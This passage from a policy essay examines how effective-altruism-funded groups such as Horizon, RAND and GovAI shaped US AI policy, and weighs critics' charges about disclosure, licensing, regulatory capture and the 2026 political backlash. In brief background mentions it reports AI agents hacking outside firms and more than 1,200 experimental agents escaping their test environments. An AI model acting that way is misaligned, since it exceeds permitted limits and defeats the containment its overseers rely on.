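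The distinction is useful, though governments often take ideas from think tanks and RAND had made its recommendations in public. Its official testified on 19 September, nearly six weeks before the signing, so anyone could have read and opposed the recommendations. RAND's reply therefore answers any charge that the substance was secret. The drafting remained hidden, because the public could not see which sentences came from RAND.

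The reply also does not address Matheny's other positions. He had sat on Horizon's advisory board, and when Biden signed the order he was one of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic, a company the order covered. The trusteeship is a more direct conflict of interest than the grants. Cruz weakened his case by wrongly calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, and his letter cites no grant condition or instruction from the funder. RAND is a large organisation with its own history in government, so its part in the order is evidence of its influence and only weak evidence of FHI's or GovAI's.

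### Cruz's inquiries

Cruz first wrote to four federal bodies in July 2024. He noted that agencies had completed the order's first set of tasks after hiring only 150 people into AI roles, and asked whether outside organisations had supplied the rest of the staff. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* named two billionaires, Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt. Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped fund posts in the White House science office. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that he and other technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration.

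Cruz concluded from this that large AI companies were steering policy from the inside. His evidence supports a weaker claim, since it concerns two wealthy individuals, one of whom had left his company. But his question about staffing was fair. In his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), Cruz noted that the agency wanted money to support 1,630 people on loan under the Act without saying where they would come from. A dozen AI fellows seem trivial compared with that number, but not compared with 150 AI hires.

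In November 2024 Cruz asked the Justice Department whether GovAI had registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires certain people and organisations doing political work for foreign interests to disclose it. FedScoop reported that he cited a San Francisco conference GovAI planned to host with the British government's AI Safety Institute. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) adds that GovAI staff had lobbied in Washington, commented on federal policy and joined an official AI safety consortium, and that a draft federal standard cited GovAI several times.

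Much of this is ordinary think-tank work, done openly, and asking in a letter whether somebody has registered does not establish that the law required it. The conference is more serious because it involved a foreign government. This complaint also differs from the ones about Horizon and RAND because it concerns GovAI's own advocacy, and Cruz did not allege that GovAI was paying anyone's government salary.

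### The Washington Examiner on export controls

The Washington Examiner reported on Horizon again in 2025 and counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split supports Horizon's claim to work with both parties. The report's main concern was export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists favour. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government.

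Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing suggests that the fellow may have had some influence, but national security conservatives have their own reasons to favour chip controls, and Banks may have picked a fellow who suited plans he already had. The example from the Bureau is even weaker evidence of influence, because administering export controls is its job.

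In April 2026 the newspaper published records about an earlier appointment. While working in the Biden White House, Matheny had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Buchanan later helped design the chip controls.

The records show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan but the government reimbursed it every month, so the public paid for his White House work. An assignment under the Act therefore doesn't prove that a salary was privately funded. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". His reply answers the claim that a donor was directing him, but not the concern that an official looking for AI experts hired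 from an institute he had founded with one donor's money.

### Disclosure and funding since 2023

The Senate requires more disclosure than the House. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires a supervisor to report who pays an outside fellow and how much, with an update every quarter. Supervisors must still report the pay on the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025) form. Compliance has been poor. POGO checked 442 reports from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 14% omitted the source of the money. The forms were also kept on paper in a Senate office when Stretton testified.

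The House had no equivalent. POGO and five other groups asked for one in POGO's *Congress* (2016) letter, and Stretton later made the same request. The 2022 ethics manual says only that a sponsor should be willing to confirm its role in writing.

The definitions of who may lend staff to federal agencies were the same in June 2026 as in 2012. Agencies no longer have to send their agreements to OPM, although OPM can ask for reports. The GAO, Congress's audit office, found in 2022 that OPM did not know how often agencies used the programme. Reporters in 2023 therefore relied on fellows' published profiles and grant records, with no complete official list to check them against.

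Horizon's funding has become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* listing, which draws on tax filings, shows that its largest donors for 2024 were National Philanthropic Trust, with $7.5 million, and Vanguard Charitable, with $3.4 million. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants without being named in the charity's public filings. The money could have come from new or old supporters, and a Senate form that correctly lists Horizon as the source of a fellow's pay would not show which.

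## Whose interests the network serves: the critics' arguments and the answers

Full disclosure would show who pays a congressional fellow, but not whose interests the fellow's work serves, and critics disagree about that. Some think the people around effective altruism draw lawmakers' attention away from harms that AI already causes, or help the largest AI companies shut out competitors. Others think the same people are too close to those companies to stop them from building something dangerous. In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration accused effective altruists of nearly the opposite: spreading fear of AI "doom" to slow the industry down. Most of these critics mean effective altruists or Open Philanthropy's grantees in general. GovAI itself matters most in the dispute over licensing.

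### Extinction and present harms

Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, from late 2023, collected complaints from researchers who thought talk of extinction was pushing other AI problems off Washington's agenda. Their argument depends on Congress having little attention to spare. In the earlier *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said people felt they would get "one shot" before lawmakers lost interest. If so, the time Congress spends on a future superintelligence leaves less for problems such as biased hiring software. The argument also depends on donors having funded only one side. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, called the money for AI fellows and staff "overwhelmingly lopsided" and said that technologists who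 disagreed had no organisations to make their case.

The best evidence came from Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, who said that people who warned him about existential threats sincerely believed what they were saying, but that very few groups asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher, said that managers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pushed staff to present issues as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats long predated its first grant from Open Philanthropy. That may be true, but it does not address Connell's claim about what managers told their staff.

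Bordelon also found a Horizon fellowship document, last updated in August 2022, in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also promised "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. The document does not show that applicants were tested on their beliefs, but it makes Horizon's claim to be neutral about their views less convincing for the programme's early days.

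Other critics blame the movement for more than lost time in Congress. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru described it as based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, and argued in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) that it was driving AI research into a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. The AI Now Institute argues in *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* that existential risk often overshadowed material harms in policy fights and drew attention away from enforcing existing laws.

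Defenders reply that governments can address both near-term and existential risks. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, told Politico that working on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research. Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, also said Washington should address both kinds of risk together. But he expressed roughly the attitude critics feared when he went on to call questions about racial bias in facial recognition a "major distraction".

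In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

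The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The only hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, that rating rose by an estimated 0.11 points, which could easily have been chance.

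This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make the public care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about Congress, because the participants did not have to divide limited working time among issues. A Senate aide may care about bias as much as ever and still spend the month on bioweapons because that is what the senator's bill covers. Testing the critics' claim properly would mean counting hearings, bills and staff hours on each subject before and after the fellows arrived, and neither side has offered such a count.

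Extinction may also be a poor message for a public campaign. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that campaigns about existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Their findings suggest that a movement seeking public support has reason to talk more about present harms.

One part of the critics' case has weakened. In 2023 Venkatasubramanian called the movement's fears "speculative science fiction". By September 2026 AI agents had hacked outside companies, so the worry that developers might lose control of their systems no longer rests only on thought experiments. Those incidents were still far less serious than extinction, and they don't make biased software any less harmful.

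### Licensing and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules that should restrain an industry come to serve its leading firms. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could comply, so licensing would entrench existing monopolies. She worried that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would help bring this about.

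Her argument holds only if people in the network promoted licensing and licensing would favour the leading firms. Good evidence supports the first claim. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, recommended licensing to a House committee. His colleague Jeff Alstott wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients of his email to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said this was because the proposal was unfinished. Open Philanthropy also had close ties to the firms likely to benefit. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Luke Muehlhauser, its senior officer for AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.

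Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, disputed the second point, arguing that rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller developers, whose systems are less dangerous. But he and Raji were talking about different firms. A start-up making small models might well gain from such rules. Raji's argument is about start-ups trying to catch OpenAI, which would have to meet the same rules on a fraction of OpenAI's budget. Whether licensing protects incumbents therefore depends on where the threshold is set and how much a licence costs.

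Hanson told Politico that many effective altruists think a few closely watched companies are safer than many, so they are in no hurry to make the industry less concentrated. Someone who sincerely believes that could support rules that happen to suit OpenAI without being corrupt. The companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners".

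The white paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) is the case that involves GovAI most directly. Four of its 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation. Eight listed an AI company or its research lab: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere. The others came mostly from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or DeepMind. Jade Leung and Miles Brundage, who had moved to OpenAI from GovAI and FHI, were both authors. Muehlhauser and Helen Toner were among those thanked for comments. OpenAI published the paper on its website as *Frontier AI regulation* (2023).

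*Frontier AI Regulation* concerns "frontier" models, which it defines as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It calls for a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what companies are building, and some way to enforce the standards. To enforce them, a government could license the release of frontier models, and possibly their development, or it could give a supervisory body power to punish companies that break the rules. GovAI's summary of the paper says the right system "may even include licensing requirements". The paper also says that governments should urgently address the risks of current AI, so it is poor evidence of a deliberate attempt to crowd out attention to those risks.

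A sceptic could fairly object that companies were helping to make the case for rules they could afford to follow. "Frontier AI Regulation" offers some answers. It argues that self-regulation would probably not be enough, which is an awkward claim for company employees to sign. It warns against overregulation, calls for standards to come from a process with many kinds of participants, and leaves the exact scope of the rules to a wider group. It also states that being listed as an author does not mean that a person endorses every claim, or that their employer endorses any. That note is reasonable for a paper with 24 authors, but it leaves readers unable to tell which of them supported licensing.

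Two people close to *Frontier AI Regulation* were franker about the companies' interests. A commentary for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where one of the paper's lead authors worked, said that industry had a "clear conflict of interest" over the details of regulation. Its writer thought some form of licensing would probably be necessary, but wanted regulators to consult academia and civil society first. In an online discussion, one of the paper's authors described the broad coalition behind it as its main value, but admitted that the coalition had probably weakened the recommendations. The author also thought loud calls for regulation from industry could backfire, because people might suspect ulterior motives. This can be read as a sensible worry about trust, or as a reason for companies to prefer that GovAI argue for regulation instead.

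Later events fit Raji's prediction only partly. According to the AI Now Institute, Altman was lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months of telling Congress that regulation was "essential". In 2026 the White House considered requiring government testing and approval before companies released new models. Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI rules, reported opposition from free-market think tanks and policy advisers aligned with industry. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence on government, wrote that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly persuaded Trump in May to drop an order regulating frontier models, and that Trump later brought back a weaker one.

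Many leaders of big companies and their allies oppose licensing, which suggests that it is not simply a gift to those companies. But Musk and Zuckerberg do not run the two firms Raji had named, and a company can also capture regulation by weakening it. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines capture as industry bending regulation towards private rather than public welfare, which covers both licensing that favours big companies and weakened rules. Wei wrote the study as a fellow at RAND, so at least some people in organisations funded by Open Philanthropy take the problem seriously. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), goes further and describes the companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

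### Too close to the companies

Some people who fear advanced AI want the effective altruism movement to oppose AI companies far more strongly. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement's ties to the industry left it unable to stop the companies, and that it was too willing to let AI take over the future from people. Williams wanted humanists to take the lead instead. AI Frontiers, the magazine that published his essay, also ran one by Dan Hendrycks, who warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

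Money is the simplest reason to think Williams is right. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, expected the share sale to bring "billions and billions of dollars" to the movement. Torres opposes effective altruism altogether, but the point about money doesn't depend on opposing it. If a large part of a movement's future budget depends on Anthropic's share price, a law that stopped the company from building better models would also cut the movement's grants. Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity, which answers the charge of personal greed but makes the movement's funding more dependent on the company.

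Personal ties also matter. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, who runs the company. GovAI's founder works at DeepMind, and GovAI has advised leading companies on their safety policies. People in that position may find it hard to call for shutting down their friends' work, but they also learn things that outsiders don't.

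But several people with FHI or GovAI connections have publicly criticised the companies, including Brundage after he left OpenAI. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who are on GovAI's board, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves because the pressure to make a profit was too strong. They called for government regulation but, in a point similar to Raji's criticism, warned policymakers to watch for rules that protected early leaders from competition.

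These examples show that a connection to GovAI does not silence people. They are weaker evidence that such people can restrain a company, since Brundage, Toner and McCauley all published their criticism after leaving OpenAI. Toner and McCauley had also used their votes on its board, without lasting effect. Williams's conclusion could therefore be right for a different reason than he gives. The movement's insiders may be willing to stop a company but lack the power.

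### The Trump administration's campaign

In September 2026 several leaders of AI companies called for slower development after AI agents hacked other firms. President Trump called the fears a hoax. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". The Department of War then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, an under secretary there, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness.

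A week later, a memo circulated in the White House in which a political adviser to Trump, who did not work there, claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline". The adviser accused the movement of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser also placed Dario Amodei at the movement's foundation. This is doubtful, since Toby Ord of FHI and William MacAskill are usually named as the founders, though Torres also counts Amodei among the earliest effective altruists.

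Neither the officials' remarks in these reports nor the memo passages that Axios quoted name FHI or GovAI. The memo's target is Anthropic, though readers may take the word "pipeline" to mean fellowships and placements. The attack is therefore evidence of how the administration sees effective altruism, but hardly evidence about GovAI's alumni.

Two press investigations supported the administration's story. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), in the Washington Examiner, reported that Anthropic's allies were backing organisations that warned about AI. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in the student newspaper the Stanford Review, alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-imposed slowdown. It focused on an open letter of 28 July signed by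 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped to organise the letter.

Wang documented real connections. One of Guidelight's leaders spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked at Longview Philanthropy, which also funds GovAI. But such connections show only that people knew each other or shared a donor, not that they had a plan. The letter also came after OpenAI and the company Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped their test environments, an event that no campaigner had arranged.

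Wang also noted that Lieu, who had taken donations from Anthropic, introduced an "AI Kill Switch" bill two days after the disclosure. Lieu's record suggests that the escape may have changed his mind. In 2023, when a campaigner pressed him to restrict open-source AI, he was noncommittal and doubted that the threat was as great as such groups said. When he introduced the bill in 2026, he cited the escape and said the danger was "no longer theoretical". The donations may also have influenced him, but only the escape explains the timing.

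Anthropic's leaders answered mainly by denying that they belonged to the effective altruism movement. Daniela Amodei had said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother has also said he is not a member. These denials are hard to weigh because a person can hold most of a movement's beliefs without accepting its name, and Scribner noted that Time magazine had found deep ties to effective altruism among the company's early staff and funders.

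Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work helped inspire effective altruism, defended the movement in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), calling the criticism "bad faith attacks". He pointed to the lives saved by charities the movement supports. He also argued that its members had warned a decade earlier that AI might not do as people wished, and that the hacking incidents had confirmed the warning. The charities are irrelevant to an argument about AI policy. The warning is more relevant, but the fact that AI systems can disobey does not settle whether a slowdown is the right response.

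Some critics of the campaign thought it was a distraction from growing public concern. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A politician who calls this worry a fringe obsession is therefore describing a view that most Americans hold, though a single poll cannot show whether the movement's campaigning produced it. The administration had itself considered approving models before release only months earlier, which is hard to reconcile with treating the idea as an effective altruist plot.

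Writers on the left also attacked effective altruism that autumn, without siding with Trump. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, thought the movement had far worse excesses than "AI doomerism". Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced it to justify an oligarchy.

### Where the accusations conflict

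Trump's officials and Raji both want less talk of extinction, but the officials want to prevent regulation, while Raji wants lawmakers to regulate the products people already use. Williams wants people to take extinction more seriously and to stop relying on the companies. A GovAI researcher who tried to satisfy one of these critics would usually confirm another's suspicions. Keeping more distance from Anthropic, for example, would please Williams, but Sacks would take it as more hostility to the industry.

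The network also cannot easily be both a tool of AI companies and a campaign to stop them, unless a leading company supports rules that slow everybody because it can bear the cost better than its rivals. Anthropic's political donations give some reason to suspect this, but critics would have to show it for a particular rule, and Anthropic's co-founder opposed licensing in 2023.

More plausibly, different people fit different descriptions. Executives at OpenAI, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded a campaign group that opposes AI regulation. An opinion article in Common Dreams reported that the group had raised $140 million. In the same year, OpenAI employees signed the July letter asking the government to slow AI development. One person can also fit both descriptions at different times. Brundage co-wrote the licensing paper as an OpenAI employee in July 2023, and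 less than two years later he publicly accused the company of rewriting its own history.
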